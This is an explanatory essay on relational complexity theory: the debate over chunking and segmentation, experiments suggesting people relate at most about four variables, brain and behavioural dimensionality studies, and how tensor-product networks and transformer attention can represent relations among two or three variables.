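A quantity that never changes can be chunked without penalty, so it doesn't count towards complexity. *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes* (1998), the reply to the commentaries printed with the original paper, illustrates this with two sets of equations. The first contains x + 4 = 7, x + 3 = 7, x + 4 = 8 and x + 3 = 8. The second contains x + 1 = 7, x + 1 = 8, x + 1 = 5 and x + 1 = 6. Every equation has five symbols, but three quantities vary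 in the first set and only two in the second, where the added number is always 1.

Segmentation means splitting a task into steps and doing them one after another. The load then depends on the most complex step, however many steps there are. For example, counting the peas in a box takes a long time, but the load stays low throughout.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how the two methods work together. The player has to move a pile of discs from peg A to peg C, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs, the largest can't go to C until the middle one has gone to B, and the middle one can't go to B until the smallest has gone to C. That plan has six variables, a disc and a peg for each of the three moves. But the player can treat the two smaller discs as one pile and plan only to move the pile to B and then the largest disc to C, which involves four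 variables. Moving the pile takes a second plan, to move the smallest disc to C and then the middle disc to B. This plan also has four variables, so no single decision involves more than four.

The developmental psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone objects to this in *To appraise developmental difficulty or mental demand, relational complexity is not enough* (1998). He argues that the theory has no explicit rules for when chunking and segmentation occur, so they become "theoretical loopholes for explaining away empirical anomalies". With four discs, the same count gives eight slots for the opening plan, yet people solve the puzzle. Whenever people manage a task despite a high count, a defender of the theory can say afterwards that they must have used some chunking.

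Halford and colleagues answer that the count follows rules. People cannot use a chunk and the relations inside it in the same decision, and they cannot separate pieces of information that interact. Before counting, the analyst also has to work out how people do the task and check that account against evidence. Halford and colleagues add that they predicted the effects of complexity on several tasks, including one with a balance scale, before anyone had observed those effects.

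These rules exclude some excuses, but an analyst can't use them to work out which chunks a particular person has learned. Experimenters can get round this by using unfamiliar material, such as the heights of people the participants have never met. The problem is harder to avoid when experts think about their own field. Phillips, a co-author of the 1998 paper, had already warned in *Measuring relational complexity in oddity discrimination tasks* (1997) that the lack of a formal method "threatens to undermine" the measure's usefulness. The 1997 paper proposed using a technique from database design to find the highest arity that a task requires. Applied to odd-one-out puzzles, the technique gave a binary relation for the simple version and a ternary one for a more abstract version. A general procedure for this kind of analysis followed in 2007.

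Pascual-Leone also disputes the count for proportion, and gets six instead of four. The extra two are the idea of proportionality and the operation of taking a ratio. The two ratios count once because they work the same way. Pascual-Leone also objects that the 1998 paper gives proportion the same complexity as "John played cricket at the Oval on Sunday", which is obviously much simpler.

Halford and colleagues reply that the cricket sentence has no definite complexity. It is a single row, and a single row can be recovered after any split, so the test can't determine how many variables it relates. They also reply that the ratios in a proportion count as variables only if the person computes them. Someone checking whether 4/8 equals 12/24 can work out that each side is 0.5 and then compare them, which replaces the quaternary relation with two ternary ones handled in succession. But to understand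 why the method is valid, the person has to grasp how all four numbers are connected, so the count is four. Halford and colleagues have the stronger argument, since an operation that stays the same from problem to problem isn't a variable. Their answer does leave proportion with two counts, one for carrying out a known method and one for understanding it.

### The same problem in words and in numbers

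If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The psychologist John Sweller had analysed this puzzle in 1993, and most people find it maddening. Number the days from Sunday as 1, so that Friday is 6, and call tomorrow x. The day before yesterday is three days before tomorrow, and the puzzle becomes

x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6

5 − 2 is 3, and 3 − 1 is 2, so x + 2 = 6 and x is 4, which is Wednesday. Each step relates three numbers.

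The two versions have the same structure, and Sweller inferred in a commentary that they must also have the same relational complexity. The measure would then fail to explain why one is so much harder. Halford and colleagues reply that the same structure doesn't guarantee the same mental process. Anyone who has learned school algebra knows how to break up the equation and needs almost no planning, but the puzzle has no such ready method. To find one, a person first has to represent how the days in the sentence relate to each other, and this step creates the load. Translating the puzzle into the equation doesn't avoid the load, because the translation requires understanding the same relations as a whole.

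This plausibly explains why the puzzle is hard, but it is not a measurement. The reply doesn't give the number of variables the planning step relates, so it's impossible to check whether that number is high enough to explain the difficulty.

It also follows that a concept's relational complexity can differ between people. Halford and colleagues accept this, and define the complexity of a task as the number of interacting variables that a person must represent at once in its hardest step, using the least demanding strategy available to humans. The strategy can change with the setting. Children who hear "red above green" and "green above blue" can build the tower one pair of blocks at a time. If they have to say in advance whether red or blue will be higher, they must combine the two statements in their heads.

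In *On the psychological reality of parallel relational architectures*, Chalmers and McGonigle (1998) take the argument about strategies further and ask why people would ever process several variables together when they could process them in series. On their reading of the split-and-rejoin test, ordering eight objects by size should involve an eight-variable relation. That is far more than an adult can process, yet children can do the task at around age seven. If children do it by breaking the task into ternary steps, Chalmers and McGonigle ask why they wouldn't use binary steps and save more effort.

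McGonigle and Chalmers's own research gives this some support. They trained squirrel monkeys to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. When the monkeys then saw B and D together for the first time, they chose B 90 per cent of the time. A model can reproduce this apparent transitive inference without representing any relation between the items. In the model, the animals simply build up stronger preferences for some items than for others.

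Halford and colleagues agree about the monkeys, and agree that people avoid unnecessary effort. But they argue that a task is only as complex as its hardest step, so ordering eight objects doesn't take an eight-variable relation. Suppose the comparisons arrive in random order. A > C gives the order AC. A > B then leaves two possibilities, ABC and ACB, and B > C leaves only ABC. On their analysis, this step relates three items, and longer series need no step more complex than this.

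Chalmers and McGonigle could still say that the last step compares only B with C, since A is already in front. With the objects on a table, that is surely how most people would do it, and the reply concedes this for children who move blocks around as each comparison arrives. The ternary count is more convincing when someone hears all the premises once and has to combine them mentally. The dispute is therefore largely about the conditions of the task, since a pencil and paper can lower its relational complexity without changing the concept.

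### Arity and interaction order

Halford and colleagues compare relations to experiments studied with analysis of variance, a statistical method for working out how several factors affect a result. Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the other, as money and importance do in the choice of a restaurant. In their reply, they call the need to consider such factors jointly the core of their method. But the number of variables in a relation can be very different from the number that interact.

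A student's total mark over ten exam papers, y = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀, relates eleven variables. If the marks can be any numbers, the split-and-rejoin test can't break this relation into smaller ones, because any ten of the values can occur together and only all ten together determine the eleventh. In general, a sum of n inputs has an arity of n + 1. But one more mark on any paper raises the total by one, whatever the marks on the other papers. The inputs therefore don't interact in the analysis-of-variance sense, and a person can understand each paper's contribution separately.

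Comparing a sum with a product makes the difference clearer:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ × x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to the sum. It adds nothing to the product when x₂ is 0, and adds 1 when x₂ is 1. Writing f for the result, the size of the interaction is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

which is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the sum and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the product. Both relations are ternary, but only the product requires someone to consider the two inputs jointly.

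The interaction order of a rule is the smallest number k for which the rule is a sum of pieces that each use at most k inputs. The exam total has an interaction order of 1. The formula y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅ relates six variables but has an interaction order of 2, because no piece uses more than two inputs. Parity, which is whether a list of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones, has the highest possible order, equal to the length of the list.

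Unlike arity, interaction order can change with the scale of measurement. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so for positive numbers the interaction between x₁ and x₂ disappears if we measure everything in logarithms. Proportion also becomes additive, as log a − log b = log c − log d, though it still relates four variables. An analyst who reports an interaction order therefore needs to state the scale, and preferably use one that people would actually choose.

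Neither count measures the load of adding up the exam marks. A person can keep a running total and add one mark at a time, so each step relates three numbers: the old total, the next mark and the new total. This works because the running total is an extra variable. It wasn't in the original table, and the split-and-rejoin test, as Halford and colleagues apply it, doesn't introduce it.

| Question | Suitable count | Exam total |
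|---|---|---|
| How many values does it take to check whether a combination is allowed? | Arity, after trying to split the relation | 11 |
| How many inputs must someone consider jointly to understand their effects? | Interaction order | 1 |
| How many variables does a person handle at once when working it out? | Arity of the hardest step | 3 |

The arity of the hardest step is the most relevant of these measures for judging a claim that people cannot grasp some concept in a model, but finding it requires knowing a procedure that people could follow, and an unfamiliar concept may not have one yet. An analyst can then use interaction order as a substitute, estimating it by varying the inputs and recording the outputs. If the interaction order is low, people can learn the concept a piece at a time, although there may be a great many pieces. A high interaction order is less informative, because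 the concept may have a step-by-step procedure that nobody has found.

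## What the human limit of about four variables applies to

An analyst who has found the arity of a concept's hardest step will want to compare it with the estimated human limit of about four. That limit applies only to interacting variables that an adult relates in a single decision, working mentally on unfamiliar material. The most direct evidence comes from *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), an experiment by Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain.

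### The cake problems

Chunking and segmentation let people finish complicated tasks without relating many variables at once, which hides the limit. The experimenters therefore chose statistical interactions, because nobody can interpret the factors in an interaction one at a time. They used fictitious data so that participants couldn't rely on chunks they had learned earlier.

Participants saw a bar graph and an incomplete sentence, and had to complete the sentence so that it described the graph. One topic was cakes. Every factor had two levels, such as fresh and frozen. This table has the same structure, with invented ratings:

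| Cake | Fresh | Frozen | Preference for fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iced chocolate | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Iced carrot | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Plain chocolate | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Plain carrot | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The top two rows contain a two-way interaction: people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. All four rows together contain a three-way interaction. The preference for fresh cakes is 3 points stronger for carrot than for chocolate if the cakes are iced, but only 1 point stronger if they are plain. A four-way interaction would add another factor, such as whether the recipe is rich or low-fat. The graph would then need 16 bars, and the reader would have to say whether this gap between iced and plain cakes is wider for rich recipes than for low-fat ones. Halford describes such problems as "relations between relations between relations between pairs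 of bars" in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005).

Graphs with more bars take longer to read, whatever their structure. To control for this, the experimenters compared each three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that together had the same number of bars (8) and about as much text. They compared four-way problems with pairs of three-way problems in the same way.

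The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in interpreting this type of data. Their accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way problems, and on a five-way problem they did no better than chance. Their confidence fell too. According to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news release about the experiment, they made remarks such as "I just lost track" after the four-way and five-way problems. Halford's team concluded that a structure with four variables is at the limit of human capacity.

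### How firm the number is

Testing experts is a sensible way to find an upper limit, because their failures can't be due to not knowing what an interaction is. But thirty people are too few to show how the limit varies across the population. People who read statistical graphs for a living also see far more two-way and three-way interactions than five-way ones, so some of the decline may come from lack of practice.

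The five-way result is harder to interpret than the drop from three-way to four-way. With two levels per factor, a five-way graph has 32 bars, and the graphs in the matched comparisons had at most 16. *Integrating decision trees with ANOVA for enhanced interaction visualisations* (2026) notes that standard plots spread a high-order interaction over many panels, each showing only part of it. People might therefore fail to understand five-way interactions partly because of how the graphs display them.

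Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, reused the cake problems with 86 college students, most of whom knew little about interactions. The students saw a worked example of each type and practised once with feedback. They then answered two problems of each type, choosing from four options.

| Problem | Students with both answers right | Average time |
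|---|---|---|
| Pair of two-way interactions | 75 of 86 | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 65 of 86 | 36 seconds |
| Pair of three-way interactions | 63 of 86 | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 50 of 86 | 65 seconds |

The drop from three-way to four-way problems appears again, but more than half of the 86 students still got both four-way problems right, when guessing would produce about five such students. Du and Sun mainly tested whether inventing analogies beforehand helps, and the type of warm-up affected the students' speed but not their accuracy. They didn't include a five-way problem, so their study can't check the chance-level result.

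In another of their experiments, the number of variables made very little difference. They asked 220 students to work out the order of three letters from three comparisons, or of four letters from four comparisons, without taking notes. The average scores were 9.66 and 9.52 out of 10. People can build up an ordering one letter at a time, which may be why the extra letter lowered the score so little. *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together* (2026) also found that the effect depends on the task. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 per cent as relational complexity rose, compared with 30 to 40 per cent in an earlier study with a different puzzle.

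There is also some doubt about whether the limit is four or five variables. The 1998 paper by Halford and colleagues counts the outcome as a variable, so a four-way interaction relates five variables (four factors and the rating). In the 2005 experiment, the same problem counts as four. There is some justification for this in the wording of the sentences, which presents "people prefer fresh cakes to frozen cakes" as a single unit and so combines the rating with one of the factors. That leaves the preference, the flavour, the icing and the richness. This seems to me a reasonable description of how people read the sentences, but it depends on a chunk that the experimenters supplied.

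Halford has also allowed that a minority of adults can relate five variables under the best conditions. If a concept's hardest step relates five variables, that is therefore only weak evidence that people cannot grasp it. A step with eight variables that nobody can split would be much stronger evidence.

A person with a pencil could solve the five-way problem with 31 subtractions, each of which relates only three numbers. Subtracting the 32 bars in pairs gives 16 preferences, subtracting those in pairs gives 8 differences, and repeating this gives 4, 2 and then 1. The person might still not understand the interaction, just as someone can check a proportion without seeing why the method works. Another possible explanation for the failures in the experiment is that participants tried to do the subtractions in their heads and ran out of memory for the intermediate results.

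People who can't relate all the variables may still get most of a problem right. Halford and colleagues compare them to a researcher who runs an experiment with three factors and analyses it two factors at a time. Someone who ignored the icing in the cake table would find that the preference for fresh cakes averages 1.5 points for chocolate and 3.5 for carrot. Both averages are correct, but they don't show that flavour matters three times as much when the cakes are iced. A person could learn a lot about a model's concept this way and still miss the part that depends on all the variables at once.

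### Evidence from before 2005

The 1998 paper already included a rough estimate from a survey. Halford's group asked 30 academics and graduate students for the most complex interaction they could interpret unambiguously and with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way. The most common answer implies four variables, counting the outcome. Halford and colleagues attribute the spread to the test's imprecision, but it could equally reflect real differences between people. The survey also measured what people believe about their own ability rather than the ability itself.

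A dual-task study by Maybery, Bain and Halford in 1986 measured load more directly. Participants worked on problems like "Tom is taller than John, John is taller than Mike" while responding as fast as they could to an occasional signal. The more capacity the main task takes up, the slower these responses should be. They were slower when participants had to combine two premises than in control problems that didn't require this. *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective* cites this result as confirmation that considering premises jointly imposes a load.

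The psychologist David Navon objected that two simultaneous tasks may interfere with each other even if they don't draw on a shared capacity. The reply points to a design that avoids this problem. Participants perform the second task only alongside an easy version of the main one, and researchers then test whether their performance predicts how well they do on a hard version by itself. The reply also argues that interference is unlikely to explain so many different effects of complexity. Either way, the 1986 study shows only that combining premises takes effort, not that people run out of capacity at four variables.

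A sentence from the 1998 paper produces a similar load without any statistics: "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." It means that the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. Each clause is easy to understand on its own, but in the original sentence the reader has to assign three people to five roles at more or less the same time, because no verb's subject or object is certain until the end.

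### Holding items and relating variables

The limit on relations is easy to confuse with the better-known limits on how many separate items a person can keep in mind. George Miller proposed in 1956 that people can handle about seven chunks, and in 2001 Cowan reduced the estimate for short-term memory to about four.

Halford and colleagues illustrate the difference between storing numbers and relating them with the mental addition of 79 and 86. A person adds 9 and 6 to get 15, which relates three numbers (9, 6 and 15), and then has to store the 5 while working on the tens. A list of digits can put a heavy load on storage without requiring any complex relation. In their reply to Navon, they count remembering digits in order as a binary task, however long the list is, if the person stores each digit with its position. Remembering a ten-digit telephone number this way therefore has lower relational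 complexity than the proportion 4/8 = 12/24, which is quaternary.

But the 1998 estimate of four variables rests partly on studies of items. Halford and colleagues argue that people should be able to process as many variables as chunks at once, because both are independent units of information of any size. For chunks, they cite Broadbent's 1975 finding that people recall items in groups of about three, and Fisher's 1984 finding that people scanning a display most often process four items at once, with a range of three to five. The inference from chunks to variables is questionable, because people might have different capacities for the two even though both are independent units. The 2005 experiment is valuable partly because it doesn't depend on this inference.

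Phillips, Niki and Luo tested the two kinds of limit against each other in *An fMRI study of relational complexity effects*. They showed six Japanese university students lists of three pairs of kanji, the Chinese characters used in Japanese writing, then asked whether a test pair had been in the list. The lists they call unary used six characters in the pattern AB, CD, EF. Each character has only one partner, so A alone identifies the pair AB. The lists they call binary used four characters in the pattern AB, CB, AD. A and B each have two partners, so a student needs both characters to identify the pair AB.

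Brain scans showed more activity for the four-character lists than for the six-character lists in prefrontal and parietal areas that researchers associate with working memory. This is the opposite of what we would expect if load depended on the number of items. The students made an average of 2.8 errors on the four-character lists and 6.2 on the six-character lists, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

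The result suggests that relations add a load of their own, but six students are a very small sample, and the analysis didn't correct for the number of brain locations it tested. Greater brain activity also doesn't measure how close someone is to a limit. Both types of list involved far fewer than four related variables.

Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating cognitive capacity from knowledge*, later proposed that the limits on memory and reasoning have a common cause. Both may depend on binding, or recording which value fills which role. A person has to bind each word to its position to remember a list in order, and bind John, tennis and the school to their roles in an event to relate them.

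Later research on memory fits this proposal. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people word lists of different lengths and tested them on a randomly chosen word. Longer lists led to more errors, but the wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list. People still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which was which. Huang and Pashler, among others, have found limits of only one or two when people have to remember which visual feature belongs to which place.

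Researchers still disagree about the number of items too. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared Cowan's model, which has four units, with Pascual-Leone's, which has seven. They tested whether viewing time, or the mental operations that a model counts as units, could explain the difference. In 1998, Halford's group objected that Pascual-Leone's position implies people can process seven dimensions in parallel from the age of 15, and that he offers no evidence for this. The estimate for relations has been more stable. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* (2015) still gives four entities in a single decision for young adults, three for most five-year-olds and two for most two-year-olds.

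### Vision, association and space

Halford and colleagues say their theory doesn't apply to vision or other specialised processes that work on one type of input. These processes handle much more information at once, but a person can't redirect them by thinking. You can't choose to have your visual system process light differently in the way you can choose to multiply two numbers instead of adding them.

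Their reply to the commentaries also exempts associative processes, which rely on learned connections or preferences, from the limit. The squirrel monkeys that chose B over D may have used such a process. People also use one when they form a prototype, a general impression of a category, from many examples. A simple three-layer network can learn a prototype without representing any relation explicitly.

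These exemptions matter for testing whether people have understood a model's concept. Someone who has seen thousands of chess positions with the machine's scores might learn to predict a new position's score by feel, even if the concept relates ten variables. The limit of four would only prevent them from reasoning through all ten variables in a single step, for instance to explain how the score would change if several of them changed together. A test of prediction alone can't distinguish this kind of reasoning from prediction by feel.

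The limit doesn't apply to dimensions of space either, although Halford has suggested that it does. The university's news release quotes him as saying that people can conceive of at most four dimensions and couldn't understand the world if it had five. This confuses the two meanings of "dimension". People can calculate in a five-dimensional space even though they can't picture it. To find the distance between two points, they square the difference along each of the five axes, add the squares and take the square root. They can deal with one axis at a time, so no step has to relate all five.

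### How many dimensions a brain uses

Brains, like artificial networks, represent things with many units. In a 2019 study, Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice while the mice saw 2,800 natural images. They showed each image twice to separate the response to the image from random variation. Each response is a list of about 10,000 numbers, one per neuron, so the researchers could analyse it much like a network's activations. They ranked the directions in the space of neural activity by how much the responses to different images varied along them.

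In the mice's representation of the images, the variation along the nth direction was roughly proportional to 1/n, so the tenth direction had about a tenth as much variation as the first and the hundredth about a hundredth. This pattern continued for hundreds of directions without a clear cut-off, whereas the variation would have dropped to almost nothing after the first few if the mice had used only a few dimensions. If the 1/n rule held exactly for 1,000 directions, the first ten would account for only 39 per cent of the variation. It is therefore hard to give the representation a single number of dimensions, but any reasonable number would be far above four.

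In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, a region involved in planning and working memory. The monkeys saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember both objects and their order. The experimenters tested this memory in two ways. The 4 possible first objects, 3 possible second objects and 2 types of test make 24 conditions.

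The average responses to 24 conditions can span at most 24 dimensions, and the monkeys' neural activity came close to that maximum. But the task has only three variables: the first object, the second object and the type of test. If each variable had added its own contribution to the activity independently, the responses could have spanned at most 8 dimensions. The other dimensions came from neurons that responded to particular combinations of the variables. When the monkeys made mistakes, the number of dimensions fell, even though the researchers could still tell from the activity which objects the monkeys had seen. The extra dimensions therefore seem to be linked to performing the task correctly.

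We don't have recordings of this kind for most human concepts, but researchers can estimate dimensions from people's behaviour. Hebart and colleagues showed people three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. In 2020 they used 1.46 million of these judgements about 1,854 objects to fit a model with 49 dimensions, many of which had an obvious meaning, such as being an animal or metallic.

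The model gives each object a score on every dimension. To find the similarity of two objects, it multiplies their scores on each dimension and adds the results. Suppose there are only two dimensions, "animal" and "food", and a dog scores (0.9, 0.1), a cat (0.8, 0) and a loaf of bread (0, 1). The similarity is 0.72 for dog and cat, 0.1 for dog and bread, and 0 for cat and bread. The dog and the cat are the most similar pair, so the model picks the bread as the odd one out.

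The later analysis of 4.7 million judgements raised the count to 66 dimensions. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* reports that 12,340 people made the judgements, and uses the dimensions to predict brain responses in three volunteers who viewed thousands of object images in a scanner. *Core dimensions of human material perception* (2025) found 36 dimensions in 1.8 million judgements of materials such as wood or fabric.

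None of this contradicts the limit of four, because nobody had to relate all 66 dimensions in one decision. On each trial, a person compared three objects, and perhaps two or three dimensions mattered for that comparison. The 66 dimensions summarise what thousands of people paid attention to over millions of trials.

### Comparing models with people

In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues gave the same odd-one-out task to two older AI models, a version of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini Pro Vision. They collected millions of judgements and fitted the same type of model to them. The fitted models again used 66 dimensions, many of which resembled the human ones. People relied on both the appearance and the meaning of objects, whereas the AI models relied more on meaning.

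The identical count of 66 is not strong evidence of similarity, because the number depends on the amount of data and on how strongly the method discourages extra dimensions. The human count rose from 49 to 66 when Hebart and colleagues had about three times as many judgements. The resemblance between the human and machine dimensions is more informative. Du and colleagues' comparison is still the right sort, because they used the same task and method for people and machines.

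A model's width is more like the number of neurons in a recording. GPT-2 XL has a width of 1,600, and the number of neurons recorded in the mice was about 10,000. To compare how varied the activity is, researchers could show the same images to an animal and a network and apply the same estimator to both. The human limit of four doesn't belong in these comparisons because it doesn't measure neural activity.

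To compare how many variables people and models can relate, researchers should give both the same relational problems under similar conditions and add variables until each begins to fail. A language model that writes out its intermediate steps should be compared with a person who has pencil and paper. To judge whether a person can grasp a particular concept, researchers should compare the number of variables in its hardest step with the limit of four. If a concept takes up 300 directions in a model, that number should instead be compared with the number of dimensions in brain activity, which can be about 24 in a monkey doing a task with three variables.

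## Whether more dimensions mean more related variables

Comparing a model's dimensions with the number of variables people can relate would make more sense if models with more dimensions could relate more variables. There is good reason to expect this, because in some methods of storing a relation, each added variable multiplies the number of units (each holding a single number) that the network needs. If language models stored relations this way, only very wide models could relate many variables at once, and a model's width would be a clue to the complexity of its concepts.

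### Storing a relation by multiplying vectors

Suppose a network has one vector for John and another for Mary. To store the fact that John loves Mary, it has to record who loves whom, which is called the problem of binding. Adding the vectors records only who is involved, because the sum is the same in either order.

A tensor product multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. If John is (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), putting John first gives a grid with the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), while putting Mary first gives (3, 6) and (1, 2). The grids differ, so the order isn't lost. A third vector, for "loves", turns the grid into a block of numbers, and every further vector multiplies its size.

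Halford and colleagues use this method in their network model, which has one vector for the relation's name and one for each variable, or argument. If each vector has length n, a relation with r arguments takes n^(r+1) units.

| Relation | Vectors multiplied | Units if n = 16 | Units if n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unary | 2 | 256 | 64 |
| Binary | 3 | 4,096 | 512 |
| Ternary | 4 | 65,536 | 4,096 |
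| Quaternary | 5 | 1,048,576 | 32,768 |

To retrieve whom John loves, the network multiplies the stored block by the vectors for "loves" and John and adds up the results, which gives the vector for Mary. It can fill in any missing part this way, so a network that stores 2 + 3 = 5 can complete both "2 + 3 = ?" and "? + 3 = 5". Recall is exact if the vectors for different values are at right angles.

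The same units can hold many facts, because the network can add one block to another. In simulations by Halford's group, a ternary network held addition and multiplication facts together without interference, and changing the name vector switched it from adding to multiplying. The number of units needed therefore depends on how many variables the relation has, not on how many facts the network stores. Halford and colleagues suggest that people can handle only a limited number of variables because active units use up mental resources. With vectors of length 16, a quaternary relation needs 16 times as many units as a ternary one.

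Even with this method, the number of units doesn't determine the arity. A network with 4,096 units can hold a binary relation over vectors of length 16, a ternary one over vectors of length 8, or one with five arguments over vectors of length 4. With vectors of length 64, it has room for only one argument. Shorter vectors allow more arguments but fewer possible values for each, since at most eight vectors of length 8 can be at right angles to one another. Someone who knows only that a layer has 4,096 coordinates can't tell how many variables it relates, or whether it uses tensor products at all.

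The formula also overstates how many units a network needs in practice. Halford's group deleted 93.75 per cent of the 1,048,576 units in a quaternary network. The remaining 65,536, the same number as in an intact ternary network, still reliably distinguished stored facts from false ones. Deleting units works best when the network stores few facts relative to its number of units.

### Methods that need fewer units

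In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a method that needs fewer units. Each role, such as lover or loved, has its own vector. The network multiplies the lover vector by John's vector and the loved vector by Mary's. Each multiplication produces a grid of numbers, and the network adds the two grids. Because the grids share units, a fact with r arguments needs only about n × r units. With n = 16, this is 32 for a binary fact and 64 for a quaternary one.

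Halford and colleagues object that this method fails when a network stores several facts in the same units. Suppose it stores 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9. Its units then record that 2 and 4 were first numbers, 3 and 5 were second numbers, and 5 and 9 were totals, but not that 2 goes with 3 rather than with 5. Giving each fact its own set of units would solve the problem, but the 256 facts of addition on a clock with 16 hours would then take 256 × 48 = 12,288 units. A tensor product could hold them all in 16³ = 4,096 units. Both counts leave out the relation's name. With separate units for each fact, Smolensky's method uses fewer units than the tensor product only up to 85 facts.

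This matters less if the network needs only a few facts active at once and can keep the rest in long-term memory. The 1998 paper accepts that a network could save units this way by working through the facts in series, which takes longer.

Tony Plate, a computer scientist, found that a method called circular convolution doesn't need more units for more variables. It starts with the same grid of products and adds them along diagonals that wrap around at the edge, which leaves n numbers. For the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3), the grid has the rows (0, 1, 3), (0, 2, 6) and (0, 0, 0), and adding along the wrapped diagonals gives (6, 1, 5). The result is as short as the original vectors, so the network can add it to other bound pairs without using more units. One version that Plate described in 1994 used 512 units for 840 different combinations of roles and values.

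Compressing nine numbers into three loses information, so retrieval produces only an approximate copy of the original vector. Each further pair adds noise. The network therefore needs a clean-up memory, which compares the noisy copy with every vector the network has stored and picks the closest one.

| Method, with vectors of length 16 | Units for one binary fact | Units for one quaternary fact | Main drawback |
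|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product with a name vector | 4,096 | 1,048,576 | Size |
| Role–filler binding | 32 | 64 | Mixes up facts that share units |
| Circular convolution | 16 | 16 | Noise, especially with vectors this short |

Halford and colleagues reply that the savings from convolution "may be more apparent than real". The clean-up memory has to store every fact, and in the worst case this takes more units than a tensor product would. Plate apparently hadn't built the clean-up memory as a neural network, so the comparison left out the units it would need. Halford and colleagues also doubt that convolution can handle chunking, because its vectors are already compressed.

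The reply is a good objection to the idea that convolution lets a network represent relations with no extra resources. But it doesn't restore the link between the number of arguments and the width of the activation, because a network can store its list of known vectors in its weights, which aren't part of an activation. The activation can have 512 coordinates whether the relation has two arguments or four. But to keep retrieval equally reliable, the vectors would need to lengthen roughly in proportion to the number of bound pairs, which is far slower growth than multiplying the length by n for each added argument.

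Networks can also use timing to bind roles to values. In a model by Shastri and Ajjanagadde, the units for a role fire in step with the units for its value, and each pair has its own slot in a repeating cycle. About five slots fit into a cycle without interference, which is enough for a relation's name and four arguments, and adding units wouldn't create more slots.

Halford's group attributes the heavy processing demands of relations to giving each variable its own part of the representation, either a vector or a slot in a cycle. They argue that any model with all the properties of human relational knowledge must do this. Even if they're right about people, language models may store relations differently.

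### Matching pairs and triples in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which can spread a relation across several activations. In "John loves Mary", each word has its own activation, and self-attention combines them. For each token, the model computes a short vector, the query, and compares it with another short vector, the key, from every token it can attend to. The better the match, the more of that token's content the model copies. Each comparison involves only two tokens, so relations among three might take more computation.

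In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) studied this with two tasks. In both, the network receives a list of N whole numbers. In Match2, it reports for each number whether that number and some number in the list add up to a multiple of a fixed number M. In Match3, it reports whether each number and two numbers in the list add up to a multiple of M, and the same number may be used more than once. The table shows both tasks for a list of five numbers, with M = 20.

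| Number in the list | 1 | 19 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a matching pair? | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Belongs to a matching triple? | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

A single attention layer can solve Match2 with queries and keys of only three coordinates, however long the list is. Each number becomes an angle on a clock face with 20 hours, so 1 is at 18 degrees and 19 is at 342 degrees. Two coordinates hold the cosine and sine of this angle, arranged so that comparing a query with a key gives the cosine of the sum of their angles. For 1 and 19, the angles sum to 360 degrees and the score is 1, the highest possible. A near miss, such as 1 and 18, scores 0.95. The layer multiplies the scores by a large constant, so almost all the attention goes to exact matches. The third coordinate is for a blank token, which receives the attention when nothing in the list matches.

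Match3 is much harder for one layer. Let m be the number of coordinates in each query and key, p the number of bits in each stored number, and H the number of attention heads, which are separate sets of comparisons that run side by side. Sanford and colleagues prove that there is a constant c > 0 such that, for any sufficiently large N and any M ≥ N + 1, no single layer solves Match3 for every list if

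m × p × H ≤ cN / log log N

Since log log N grows extremely slowly, the resources the layer needs grow almost in proportion to the length of the list. This holds even if the network can do unlimited processing on each token separately before and after the attention step.

In the proof, two people, Alice and Bob, each hold half the list. The first number is 0, so they only have to find out whether one of Alice's numbers and one of Bob's add up to M. Mathematicians already knew that solving some versions of this problem requires exchanging about N/2 bits. But an attention layer only takes weighted averages, so Alice could compute her half of each average and send it to Bob, using about m × p × H × log log N bits in total. If a small layer could solve Match3, Alice and Bob could solve their problem with fewer bits than it requires, so no small layer can solve Match3.

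This result connects width to arity, because going from two variables to three raises the required value of m × p × H. But the requirement also depends on the length of the list, and a layer can meet it with more heads or more precise numbers instead of wider queries. Real models may meet it easily. GPT-3 has 96 heads with 128 coordinates each. At 16 bits per number, m × p × H is about 197,000, and the model can read only 2,048 tokens at a time. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out matching triples with a single layer of GPT-3.

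### Adding layers

The theorem applies only to a single layer. Two narrow layers can solve the lists in its proof, because the first layer can detect matching pairs and the second can determine whether there were any.

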